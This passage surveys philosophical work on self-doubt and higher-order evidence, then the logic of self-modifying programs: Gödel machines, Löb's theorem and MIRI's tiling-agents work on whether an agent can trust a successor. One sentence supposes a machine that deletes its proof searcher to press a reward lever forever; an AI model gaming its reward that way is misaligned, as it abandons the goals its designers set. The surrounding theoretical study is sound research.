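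The doctor's doubt is consistent with this argument. When she is tired, she can stop using her rule for reading scans, because that rule is only part of a broader method. Her most basic method cannot require its own replacement, but it can include an instruction to be less confident after a sleepless night.

### Reflection and the doctor's doubt

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for how a person's credences should fit with those she expects to have later. Let P₀ stand for her credences now and P₁ for her credences at some later time. The Reflection principle requires, for any claim *q* and number *x*,

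P₀(*q* | P₁(*q*) = *x*) = *x*

where the bar means "on the supposition that". If she supposes that tomorrow she will be 70% sure of rain at the weekend, then on that supposition she should be 70% sure of it today. This is sensible if she expects to learn more and to reason well in the meantime. It is less sensible for someone like Ulysses, who expected the Sirens' song to cloud his judgement.

The synchronic form of the principle replaces her later credences with her present ones:

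P₀(*q* | P₀(*q*) = *x*) = *x*

Christensen calls this rule Self-Respect. It follows from coherence and self-knowledge. If the doctor has credence 0.9 in embolism and is certain that she does, then conditioning on having that credence changes nothing, and her credence in embolism stays at 0.9. But to express her doubt, she seems to need to think, "given that I am 90% sure after a night like this, the chance of embolism is more like 60%."

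The doctor could satisfy the principle again by lowering her credence to 0.6, but she needs a reason to do so. Sherrilyn Roush's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt presents this as a trilemma. If the doctor judges herself unreliable, she has a reason to revise her credence but becomes incoherent. If she revises it without making that judgment, she has no reason for the change. If she leaves it alone, she ignores the evidence about her sleep.

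The geologist who discovered her own bad record could respond coherently because she already had an opinion about what to believe if her record was bad. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, a reasoner who learns something adopts the credences she previously had on the supposition that it was true.

This rule is harder for the doctor to use. Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) explains why with the example of a pilot who works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Ground control then tells her that she has had hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, and that pilots with hypoxia feel normal but do no better than chance at such reasoning. Before take-off, she would have said that the state of her brain made no difference to what those gauge readings showed about the fuel. Likewise, the doctor would have said before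 her shift that the symptoms made embolism 90% likely, however little she slept. So if she conditionalises on both the symptoms and her lack of sleep, her credence stays at 0.9.

If a doctor learns that she is tired, the case for doubting her diagnosis depends on treating her conclusion as something that might be wrong, which conditionalising on the symptoms leaves out. Suppose the symptoms support a credence of 0.9. If she assumes that she will read them correctly, she expects a squared-error penalty of 0.09 for staying at 0.9 and 0.25 for dropping to 0.5, so if she cared only about accuracy, she might plan to ignore the news. But if her conclusions when tired are right only half the time, planning to be 90% sure of whatever she concludes has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, and dropping to 0.5 is the better plan.

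### Deferring to an ideal reasoner

One way to give the doctor a reason is to have her defer to somebody better. Christensen considered a rule on which a person's credence should match the one that an ideally rational person would have in her situation:

P(*q* | the ideal credence in *q* is *x*) = *x*

The doctor can be certain that her own credence is 0.9 while thinking that the ideal credence is probably lower, because her credences and the ideal ones are different. If she then learns that the ideal credence is 0.6, she conditionalises and moves to 0.6. This avoids the trilemma, since she has a reason to revise and never has to be incoherent. If she is unsure what the ideal credence is, she should average the possibilities, so if she is equally divided between 0.7 and 0.9, her credence should be 0.8.

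Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, showed that a natural version of the rule fails if an ideal reasoner can doubt that it is ideal. Let *I* be a complete set of credences that might be the ideal one. The rule becomes

P(*q* | *I* is ideal) = *I*(*q*)

Now let *q* be the claim that *I* is ideal. The left side is 1, because any claim is certain on the supposition that it is true. So *I* must assign credence 1 to *q*. The same holds for every candidate, so no ideal reasoner could doubt at all that it is ideal.

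That conclusion seems wrong. Elga imagines a perfectly rational pilot who hears from ground control that there is a 99% chance his air will soon be low in oxygen. Low oxygen would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. By luck his air stays normal, but he would be overconfident if he were certain of this before anyone told him.

Elga's other example involves no impairment. Someone glances at a clock face without numbers or marks, whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 17 minutes past. In a simplified version, her eyesight entitles her to be certain that it is at 16, 17 or 18, with credence ⅓ in each. If the hand is at 17, her credence that it is at one of these three should be 1. If it is at 16, she should instead have divided her credence equally among 15, 16 and 17, so her credence in the original three should be ⅔. The same is true if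 it is at 18. The rule therefore requires her credence in the original three to be the average of 1, ⅔ and ⅔, about 0.78, even though her eyesight entitles her to be certain.

Elga's amendment is to let each candidate take account of the supposition that it is ideal:

P(*q* | *I* is ideal) = *I*(*q* | *I* is ideal)

The idea is that a person who is unsure which of several advisers is the real expert should, on the supposition that a given adviser is the expert, adopt the opinions he would have if he learned this, rather than his current opinions, since he may not know that he is the expert. In the clock example, each candidate is ideal for just one position of the hand, so supposing that a candidate is ideal settles where the hand is. The viewer can therefore stay certain that the hand is at one of the three positions she takes seriously.

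Under the amendment, a person can be rational without being sure that she is. But the doctor still has to estimate, while tired, what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the symptoms and her lack of sleep.

### Trust when the evidence is uncertain

Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, accepts Elga's amendment but argues that it permits too much. Suppose a clock has a single hand that can point to any of twelve positions, and a glance entitles the viewer to divide her credence equally among the true position and the two beside it. If the hand is at 2, she should have credence ⅔ that it is at an odd number, and if it is at 3, credence ⅔ that it is at an even number. Wherever the hand is, the glance makes her favor the wrong answer about whether its number is odd or even.

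She can work this out before she looks. Without looking, she would have credence 0.5 in an odd number and a squared-error penalty of 0.25. After looking, the recommended credence has a penalty of 0.44. Elga's amended principle allows this, but it would be strange to call evidence a guide when she knows that it always misleads her. The example also requires her to be partly ignorant about herself, because if she knew that her credence in an odd number was ⅔, and was sure that this was the right response to her glance, she could infer that the number was even.

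McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects to Christensen and Elga's use of the clock, arguing that an ideal reasoner can make random errors but not systematic ones. The errors about odd and even numbers in Dorst's version are completely systematic.

Dorst's own principle, Trust, weakens the original rule by replacing "exactly" with "at least". Let *I* now stand for whatever credences the evidence supports. In its simplest form, Trust requires

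P(*q* | *I*(*q*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Supposing that the evidence makes a claim at least 70% likely, a person should be at least 70% confident in it. Trust also sets a maximum when applied to the claim's negation, so supposing that the evidence makes a claim at most 30% likely, she should be at most 30% confident in it. The full principle requires the same when she adds any further information both to what she supposes and to the evidence. The twelve-position clock violates Trust because the evidence makes an odd number at least ⅔ likely only when the number is even.

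A believer who follows Trust can still doubt what the evidence supports. Dorst describes an engineer, Mil, who has credence 0.7 that a plane is safe. Her colleagues Lois and Hiedi think the evidence supports 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Mil leaned towards Lois's view of one disputed question but raised her credence out of respect for Hiedi. If she learned that the evidence supports exactly 0.7, she would also learn that Hiedi was wrong, and her credence should fall to 0.6. The original rule would keep it at 0.7. Trust allows the fall because it concerns learning that the evidence supports at least 0.7, which leaves open the possibility that Hiedi is right.

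Dorst connects Trust with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 argument that people should expect evidence to improve their decisions. Trust specifies the conditions under which evidence has this value, but it fits the engineer better than the doctor. By the calculation above, a doctor who expected before her shift to read the symptoms correctly would also expect to become less accurate if news about her sleep lowered her credence to 0.5. The news would therefore not be worth having by her own earlier standards. Trust also sets only upper and lower limits on credence, so the doctor would need something more to work out how far her confidence should fall.

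### Correcting for a track record

The doctor might do better to look at how her past diagnoses turned out. Suppose the hospital has followed up her night shifts, and that 70% of the patients she was 90% sure had an embolism did have one. Roush proposes that she use such a record to correct her credence. Let PR stand for objective probability, which the record helps her estimate. The rule is

P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

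In words, if her credence is *x*, and claims in which she has that credence have objective probability *y*, her credence should become *y*. Here it should drop from 0.9 to 0.7. Roush derives the rule from coherence and Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires a person's credence in a claim to match what she takes its objective chance to be. The rule can also require more confidence, for example if the patients she was 60% sure about turned out to have an embolism 80% of the time.

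Roush argues that the doctor's doubt is coherent before she makes the correction, as long as she is not completely certain of both her credence and her record. Coherence alone does not tie credences to objective probabilities, so a doctor who is 90% sure of something but puts its objective probability at 0.7 violates the Principal Principle, not the laws of probability. This answers the trilemma, since she can acknowledge her unreliability and has a reason to revise. She still has to revise, and Egan and Elga's limit applies again once she follows the Principal Principle as well as being coherent and knows her own credences.

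A doctor who uses her track record to adjust her confidence in diagnoses made at night should adjust only her initial confidence. The record may show that diagnoses she was 70% sure of at night were right half the time, but that figure describes judgments she made before any correction. It does not apply when she reached 70% by correcting an initial 90%.

The kind of record also matters. Suppose that one patient in five with these symptoms has an embolism, and that the tired doctor answers correctly 60% of the time, whether or not the patient has one. If she concludes that there is an embolism, the probability that she is right is

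(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27

and not 0.6. Her reliability gives the right answer only together with how common the condition was to begin with. A record of how often her embolism diagnoses were correct already combines the two.

A simpler rule would set a person's credence to the expected reliability of her guess, regardless of how confident she was. The encyclopedia's entry describes an objection from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, in which Anton and Ana study the same evidence. Anton reasons well and concludes *q*, while Ana reasons badly and concludes not-*q*. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under the simple rule, each should be 60% sure of his or her own conclusion, so Anton should be no more confident than Ana even though he reasoned better. Sliwa and Horowitz think both should be 60% sure of *q*, which the evidence favours.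 Roush replies that Ana cannot follow this advice, because she thinks the evidence favours not-*q*. Roush's own rule starts from whatever credence a person arrived at, so Ana can follow it.

The main difficulty with this approach is choosing which record to use. The doctor has one for all her diagnoses, another for night shifts, and perhaps a handful of cases of embolism after 36 hours awake. The narrower the record, the better it fits her situation, but the fewer cases it contains. Roush concedes that nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of such a reliability figure. The doctor can allow for this by treating the figure as uncertain, which makes the correction less definite.

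### Modest, steadfast and divided reasoners

All these rules assume that someone who has reasoned well should sometimes lose confidence on learning that she may have reasoned badly. Christensen's *Rationality for the Self-Aware* (2021) gives the example of a pilot, Amelia, who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Sitka, then notices that she is at 11,000 feet, where hypoxia is a serious risk.

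Amelia could reason that the formula shows she has enough fuel, that this is the answer she got, and that hypoxia has therefore not affected her calculation. Christensen finds this plainly irrational, because it uses the calculation to establish its own reliability, and holds that she has to judge her reliability independently of the reasoning that the evidence calls into doubt. A colleague on the ground with the same readings has no reason to lose confidence, since the warning concerns only Amelia's thinking, so she has to set aside evidence that others could use.

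Philosophers who reject this, such as Michael Titelbaum and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, hold that Amelia may stay confident, because the readings still show that she has enough fuel and misleading news about her brain does not change that. This view fits the ordinary rule of conditionalisation, and it treats good reasoning as fully justifying its conclusion. Its practical weakness is that a pilot whose sums were wrong would feel just as sure as Amelia, so neither could use the advice "stay confident if you reasoned correctly" to decide whether to fly on.

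A third position is that Amelia should keep her belief about the fuel but also believe that her evidence may not support it. Philosophers call this level-splitting, or epistemic akrasia. Its defenders point out that a rule of good reasoning still applies to someone who has evidence that she broke it. Horowitz objects that such a pilot would have to explain how she reached a true belief that her evidence did not support, and could only conclude that she had been lucky. If lack of oxygen made her ignore the altimeter, she would even have to think herself lucky to have been short of oxygen.

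Christensen agrees that this would be irrational for Amelia but thinks that others can rationally hold a belief they consider irrational. Expert and persuasive professors have taught a student called Dara that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational, but that beliefs based on past experience are usually true. Dara believes that his sandwich will not poison him, and also that this belief is irrational. He has no reason to throw away his lunch, because on the theory he was taught, being irrational in this way does not make a belief less likely to be true. The sleepless doctor's case is different because tiredness makes her reasoning worse and her diagnosis less likely to be right.

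Modesty has drawbacks too. Suppose Amelia has correctly worked out that a conclusion follows from two facts on a note, and then sees from the altimeter that her reasoning may be impaired. If she becomes less sure of the conclusion while remaining sure of the facts, she is incoherent, like the volunteer who doubted his logic after drinking the drugged coffee. Christensen accepts this. The demand to be coherent can conflict with the demand to respect evidence about oneself, and even the best available response may be imperfect.

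Christensen also holds that even an ideally rational person should lose confidence in such a case. Schwarz, in *Christensen on ideal rationality* (2023), disagrees. He argues that an ideally coherent person is certain of every logical truth because she is coherent, not because she has reasoned her way to it, so evidence that her reasoning is faulty gives her no cause to doubt the result. This seems right, but such a person is no model for anyone who has to work things out. When Amelia's certainty comes from a calculation, she has reason to care whether the calculation was sound.

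Following a modest rule can also give someone reason to doubt the rule. Connie is 99% sure that people should move towards the opinions of equally good judges who disagree with them. Steadman, whom she respects as much as herself, is equally sure that people should hold firm. Following her own rule, she drops to about 50%. But now she thinks it equally likely that she should have stayed at 99%, so she averages the two figures and arrives at about 75%. Being more confident in compromise, she then gives the 50% figure more weight and drops to about 62%, and so on. Matt Weiner pointed out that there is a stable answer. If she had started out certain, the stable answer would be the credence *c* for which *c* = 0.5*c* + (1 − *c*), or ⅔.

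Christensen finds this solution odd, because the more likely Connie thinks her rule is to be correct, the more the rule lowers her confidence in it. Elga also argues that if a rule leads her to accept a rival rule, it seems to require her to follow both. Christensen replies that believing a rule is probably mistaken is different from being required to stop following it. Connie can go on compromising while thinking that this is probably irrational, just as Dara goes on trusting his sandwich. This avoids the contradiction, but only for someone who has reason to expect the rational belief to differ from the true one.

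### Reasoning as an instrument

People can easily doubt an instrument. Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 that the wall in the next room is red. She goes in, the wall looks red, and she becomes confident. Then she learns that her colour vision does no better than chance, and her credence returns to 0.5. If it had started at 0.8, it would return to 0.8. Conditionalisation handles this well because the wall's appearance was evidence, and she has learned that it was worthless.

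In a 2025 draft, Schoenfield asks whether the pilot bound for Los Angeles can treat her own reasoning in the same way. The pilot's conclusion that the gauge readings support having enough fuel would then be like the look of the wall. Before she reasons, her credence that the readings support having enough fuel is 0.5. Reaching the conclusion raises that credence, and the news about hypoxia brings it back to 0.5. Her credence that she has enough fuel rises and falls with it. She seems at first to have doubted her reasoning without breaking any rule of probability.

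But if she starts out with credence 0.5 that the readings support having enough fuel, her credence that she has enough fuel, given the readings alone, should also be 0.5. On this account, the readings by themselves support neither answer. They support an answer only when combined with the fact that she has reached a certain conclusion. But she concluded that the readings by themselves support having enough fuel. If she understood the account, she would know that this was false and could not conclude it.

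Schoenfield suggests that the pilot has two credences in the matter. Her instantaneous credence is the answer she would give within a few seconds, and her reflective credence is the one she would reach after careful thought. In setting the first, she treats the second as expert opinion. Her instantaneous credence starts at 0.5 and rises when she thinks the problem through and learns what her careful opinion is. It falls again when she learns that lack of oxygen has affected her thinking. She was unsure of her own careful opinion, not of what rationality requires. Schoenfield reports that Julia Staffel, in a 2025 book, makes a related distinction between attitudes people hold while still thinking and those they settle on at the end.

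Schoenfield presents the proposal as a sketch. It describes well what it is like to work through a hard problem, but it gives up the assumption of a unified reasoner, because it lets the pilot use her quick judgement to doubt her careful judgement, as a patient can doubt her doctor.

A believer also has to decide which doubts to take seriously. *Deferring to Doubt* (Schoenfield, 2022) describes a detective who has worked through the night and become confident that Lucy stole some jewels. His partner tells him that his late-night conclusions are no more accurate than chance. If he sets aside his reasoning about the case, he has no basis for his belief, and many philosophers think he should give it up. But few think he should give up his belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though he would have no basis for it if he set aside all reasoning from past experience.

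According to Christensen and Katia Vavova, the difference is that the detective has a positive reason to think he is wrong about Lucy, whereas the sceptic about sunrise only points out that we lack an independent reason to think we are right. Schoenfield objects that someone deciding whether to doubt cannot use this distinction. If the detective still relies on his reasoning about the case, he has good grounds for thinking that Lucy did it and that he was lucky this time, but if he has stopped relying on it, he has already given in to the doubt. Schoenfield allows that the distinction may be correct as an account of rationality, but argues that a person aiming only at the truth has no neutral position from which to adopt it.

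Schoenfield ends with the example of an engineer programming a robot to explore Mars. If the engineer were certain that the robot would always reason as programmed, she would want it to ignore Martians who told it that robots like it tend to malfunction there. If she thinks a low battery will make some of its calculations no better than guesses, she will program it to abandon those results whenever its battery is low and return to its earlier credences. But she will not want it to give up its beliefs about Earth merely because it has never been there. The robot could not find a principle that justified this particular set of doubts, because they reflect how confident the engineer was in each of its abilities. Schoenfield speculates that people may be in a similar position, because evolution may have made them sensitive to the kinds of mistakes their ancestors tended to make.

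## Self-modifying programs and the Löbian obstacle, 2003 to 2014

Schoenfield's engineer decides in advance which doubts the Mars robot will take seriously. A program that can rewrite its own code has to make some of these decisions itself, because it must judge whether the code it is about to install will reason well. If it accepts only rewrites it can prove are good, Löb's theorem limits which ones it can accept.

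### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a theoretical design for a program of this kind. The program starts with any ordinary method for acting in the world and collecting rewards, plus a second component that searches for proofs. The proof searcher uses axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own initial code and a utility function, which measures the reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.

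The search pairs programs that would rewrite the machine's code with proofs about those programs. The machine is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which states that running a given rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. Suppose the machine controls a robot that has to eat, the robot's fridge is empty at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8.30. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that a small rewrite that sends the robot out now is better than carrying on with the current code.

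Schmidhuber proved that the machine could not do better by waiting for another rewrite. If it leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and can still adopt any better rewrite later. The value of leaving the code alone therefore includes the value of those later rewrites, and the target theorem shows that making the present rewrite has a higher value. Schmidhuber's proof assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent.

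The target theorem also has to be true, which consistent axioms do not guarantee. Suppose a machine with an unlimited lifetime reasons with PA\*, whose axioms include the false claim that PA is inconsistent, and would receive a large reward for finding a contradiction in PA. The machine can prove that a rewrite that searches for one will succeed, so it adopts the rewrite and searches forever. Its designers therefore have to trust that the axioms are sound, and the machine acts on this trust whenever it runs a rewrite because of a proof.

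The machine also has to predict how its rewritten self will use proofs. Schmidhuber was often asked what would prevent later self-changes from being destructive. He answered that the machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is useful for all later changes. His answer leaves open whether the machine can find such a proof.

Suppose a machine A searches for rewrites for a limited time and then falls back on its original problem solver. Let A′ be the same machine with a faster proof checker, so that it can examine more rewrites in the same time. Although A′ seems clearly better, A has to prove that the extra rewrites A′ might adopt would not make things worse. A can prove that A′ adopts a rewrite only if there is a proof that it helps. To conclude that the rewrite helps, A also needs the statement "if my system proves that this rewrite helps, then it helps", which is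 an instance of its own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, A can prove that instance only if it can already prove that the rewrite helps. A would have to do this for every extra rewrite A′ might adopt, but the faster checker was meant to examine rewrites that A has no time for.

Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. The argument about A′ rules out the obvious proof, though the machine might find another. Other rewrites avoid the problem. For example, if the machine can earn the largest reward by pressing a lever forever, a short proof may show that it should delete its proof searcher and start pressing now. That proof does not have to cover later rewrites, because there will not be any.

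Recent programs named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes one whose tests get harder as the program improves. Its developers worried that a program judged by a fixed test cannot improve beyond what the test measures. A test can support a rewrite without any claim about the soundness of a logic, but it guarantees nothing about situations it did not cover.

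### Using a mind to examine that mind

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, published two online essays about self-trust. "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom" takes up the same problem as Alston. A person believes the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has, and she relies on the past because doing so has worked before. Yudkowsky accepted that this reasoning is circular and that nobody can avoid it. He advised examining one's mind with the mind one has, including everything it has learned about how human brains evolved and where they tend to go wrong.

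Yudkowsky did not think that using one's reasoning to justify itself proves anything to an outsider. He imagined creatures who expect the future to be unlike the past. When asked why they keep reasoning in a way that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before, which to them is a reason to expect it to work now. Their method supports itself just as ours does. A person who follows Yudkowsky's advice can find particular faults in her thinking, but she cannot use it to show that she is not one of those creatures.

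The second essay, "You Provably Can't Trust Yourself", applied Löb's theorem to people by analogy. *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can’t Trust Yourself*, a later forum post about the essay, summarises its advice as trusting thoughts because trustworthy rules produced them, not because one thinks them. A reader replied that the real mistake is to trust yourself because you trust yourself. Someone working outside PA can safely take "PA proves only truths" as a premise, since it is true. Löb's theorem applies only when a system has to prove the statement about itself.

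The essay's title overstates the theorem. In later forum discussions, readers objected that Löb's theorem rules out only one way of expressing self-trust formally, as a set of provable statements "if I prove p, then p". A reasoner might express it in other ways, for example by assigning high credence to its proofs being right or by acting on what it proves.

One reader found it odd to distrust such systems because of Löb's theorem, since mathematicians prove the theorem by reasoning of the kind PA can formalise. But the theorem does not imply that PA makes mistakes. A mathematician who accepts it is relying on her own reasoning, which she can do without having proved it sound.

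### Why an agent needs a weaker successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a workshop in November 2012, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the report. The report calls agents "tiling" if they will approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles.

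Suppose an agent takes an action only if its formal system, T, proves that the action is safe. The agent is considering building a successor that also acts only on proof but is faster and finds better plans. Building the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove that doing so is safe.

The agent cannot do this by listing what the successor will do. If it could predict every action, it could take those actions itself and would gain little from a better planner. In the same way, the programmers of a chess computer that plays better than they do cannot foresee its moves. The agent has to reason in general terms:

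1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The second step is the soundness schema for T, restricted to statements about safety. The agent also reasons in T, so by Löb's theorem it can prove an instance of this step only for an action it can already prove safe. It therefore cannot approve the successor by this argument, even though both follow the same rule. The report calls this the Löbian obstacle.

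The agent can complete the argument if the successor uses a weaker system that T proves to be sound. Suppose an action is "safe" if a certain calculation of its effects, which may run forever, never reaches a disaster. If an action were unsafe, the calculation would reach a disaster after a finite number of steps, and PA could prove this by carrying out those steps. If PA had also proved that the action was safe, PA would be inconsistent. So an agent with the axiom "PA is consistent" can conclude that any action PA proves safe is safe, and it can approve a successor that reasons in PA.

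The following table applies this to an agent that starts with three consistency assumptions. The first is that PA is consistent, and each later one is that PA plus the earlier assumptions is consistent.

| Agent | Axioms | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | PA and three consistency assumptions | One with two assumptions |
| Second | PA and two consistency assumptions | One with one assumption |
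| Third | PA and one consistency assumption | One with PA alone |
| Fourth | PA alone | None that uses all of PA |

Each successor lacks the assumption that its predecessor used to approve it. The fourth agent could continue the chain only by building successors that lack part of ordinary arithmetic. Yudkowsky compared the stock of assumptions to a telomere, a chromosome's end cap, which gets shorter when a cell divides.

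Starting with a thousand assumptions would allow a thousand successors. The designers could also give the first agent one assumption for every whole number, but its successor could have only a finite number, such as a million or a billion, and the countdown would start from there.

A long enough chain might be adequate in practice, since PA alone is sufficient for most of the mathematics that engineers use. But the agents give up their assumptions without having found evidence against them. The first agent believes all three and would keep acting on them itself, yet it cannot approve an exact copy of itself. People do not seem to become less able to justify their mathematics each time they learn a better method, so a good theory of self-improvement should not require this of a machine.

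### Chains that never run out

The report gives two constructions in which each agent can approve the next forever and no agent has to give up PA. The first uses an infinite sequence of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each one endorses the next. Each system T*ₙ* consists of PA and, for every statement p, this axiom:

"If no number up to *n* codes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then if T*ₙ*₊₁ proves p, p."

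If set theory is consistent, the condition is true for every *n*, and PA can prove it for each particular *n* by checking that number. Each system therefore proves the soundness schema for the next one.

Such systems are not obviously consistent, but we can prove that T₀ is consistent if set theory is. Suppose first that set theory contains a contradiction, and let *N* be the first number that codes a proof of one. The condition in T*ɴ*'s extra axioms is then false, so those axioms are vacuously true and T*ɴ* is sound. This makes the axioms of the system before it true as well, and repeating the argument *N* times shows that T₀ is sound. Set theory can prove all of this, so it proves "if set theory is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent". Now suppose that T₀ is inconsistent. Set theory can prove that too, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

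These systems are consistent but not sound. Yudkowsky presented the problem in a 2013 note as the procrastination paradox. A sequence of agents must press a button once, at any time. Each agent leaves the button to its successors if it can prove that one of them will press it. An agent that uses T₀ reasons that its successor will either press the button or prove that a later agent will. It takes T₁ to be sound, so it concludes that such a proof would be correct, that some later agent will press the button, and that it need not do so itself. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

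The agents in this chain can trust their successors completely, but the trust is misplaced, because each agent has proved the false statement that a later agent will press the button. As with PA\*, proving it leads to no contradiction, because the axioms also hold in structures with extra elements, where an agent presses the button at a step that comes after all the ordinary ones.

The second construction gives an agent limited trust in its own system. The system includes a symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. Under one axiom, if this same system proves a statement about κ, then either κ is 0 or the statement is true of κ − 1. The axiom is safe because it holds automatically when κ is 0, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. The axiom is therefore true for κ = 1, and so on through the whole numbers.

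An agent with this system takes an action only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. Suppose it wants to build a successor with the same system and the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor's proof guarantees κ − 1 safe steps, and the step of building the successor brings the total to κ. The agent can therefore approve a successor exactly as strong as itself. It also does not procrastinate, because if it has to press the button within κ steps, it cannot prove that waiting is acceptable when κ might be 0.

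This agent still cannot conclude that whatever its successor proves is simply true. It loses one step each time a proof passes from one agent to another, so the method suits goals that the agent can divide into steps, such as avoiding disaster for as long as possible, and is less suited to goals such as proving a theorem at some unspecified time. By the report's own account, its technical methods only partially addressed the underlying puzzles.

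Another response was to give up proof as the standard for acting. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents would approve their successors.

### Weaver's licence to act

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, kept proof as the standard but changed what an agent has to prove. He considered a machine that may perform an action once it has established some statement A. The table shows four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's report, in which the machine seemingly should be able to act but cannot.

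| Kind of trust | What the machine has established | What it cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | An assistant using the same system has proved A | A |
| Reflective | A has a proof, but one too long to write out | A |
| Reflectively coherent | For every number *n*, there is a proof that *n* has some property | Every number has the property |
| Disjunctive | Either A is true or A is provable | A |

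In the first case, the machine can ask the assistant for the proof and check every line, although it already knows what the result will be. The designers could make this check unnecessary by also letting the machine act when it has established that A is provable. That would also solve the second case, but not the last two.

The third case can arise with the machine's own consistency. If a number *g* does not code a proof of a contradiction, the system can prove this by checking *g*. If *g* does code one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including that *g* does not. The system can carry out this argument about itself, so it proves that for every *g* there is a proof that *g* does not code a proof of a contradiction. But by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove the general statement that no number codes such a proof.

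Weaver points out that telling the machine to ignore the words "it is provable that" wherever they occur would turn truths into falsehoods. For example, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. Removing the reference to proof leaves the false statement that if PA is consistent, then it is inconsistent.

Weaver's solution is to add the notion of an assertible statement, one for which somebody could give a perfect rational justification. His system includes the principle that if A, then A is assertible, but not the reverse, that if A is assertible, then A. The reverse principle would imply that the conclusion of every such justification is true, including any justification that used the principle itself.

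The reverse principle would also lead to a contradiction, much as in the knower paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". By the first principle, if L were true, it would be assertible, so L is false. With the reverse principle, the system could also conclude that L is not assertible, which is L itself. Weaver also has to give up the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, because it would let the system prove that a contradiction is assertible.

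The resulting system proves that each of its theorems is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the system cannot go on to prove that it is consistent. Weaver then adds what he calls the box rule: if the machine may act on A, it may also act on "A is assertible". This rule resolves all four cases. In the disjunctive case, for example, A is assertible whether it is true or provable, so the machine may act.

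The machine now acts on statements that it cannot itself infer to be true. Its designers have built some of its self-trust into the rule for acting, so they have to be sure that this trust is deserved. Weaver proved that if the original system is sound, the new one never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone would not be enough, because if the designers started from PA\*, the machine could prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the box rule would then permit any action for which the machine had a licensing condition.

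The box rule helps the machine use a proof that an assistant has found. It does not solve the problem of approving a successor that will act on its own, because the machine then has to endorse all the successor's future judgements in advance. Weaver suggests that one could let the successor prove theorems but forbid it to act. For a program that rewrites itself, this might mean restricting which parts of its code it can change.

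For successors that do act, Weaver requires the first agent to prove only that success is assertible to degree κ₁. A statement is assertible to degree 2 if it is assertible that the statement is assertible, and so on. The second agent uses κ₂, the third κ₃, and each number is one larger than the next. The extra degree allows each agent to accept its successor's standard. Actual whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but any finite part of the list is possible, so the axioms are consistent. Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, has a standard one.

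### Relying on a logic and stating that it is sound

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later online essay, disputes whether the obstacle is real. It reads Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as defining "trust" as one agent formally proving that another agent's conclusions will be true. In the discussion that followed, its author argued that this definition is wrong. Any agent that acts on its proofs already assumes that they describe the world correctly. This assumption concerns how the agent's formulas relate to the world, which a system of formulas cannot capture from the inside. An agent that makes this assumption should accept a proof in its logic from anyone, since the proof is as good as one of its own.

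A critic in the discussion asked how the agent would use this attitude. If the agent adds the statement "logic L is sound" to its axioms, it gets a stronger logic. It can then trust successors that use L, but not successors that have made the same addition, so it still cannot trust an agent like itself. If the agent does not add the statement, it reasons as it did before, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proofs still apply. The critic wanted to see a design for an agent that behaved differently.

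The participants came to distinguish the logic an agent relies on from the logics it states to be sound. An agent relies on a logic if it is built to accept conclusions proved in it. By Löb's theorem, an agent that proves a logic sound must rely on something stronger than that logic. The critic had assumed that one agent can trust another only if it can state that the logic the other relies on is sound, which would mean that no consistent agent of this kind could trust itself. The author thought a definition of trust with this result must be wrong, and proposed that an agent trusts another if it relies on what the other proves.

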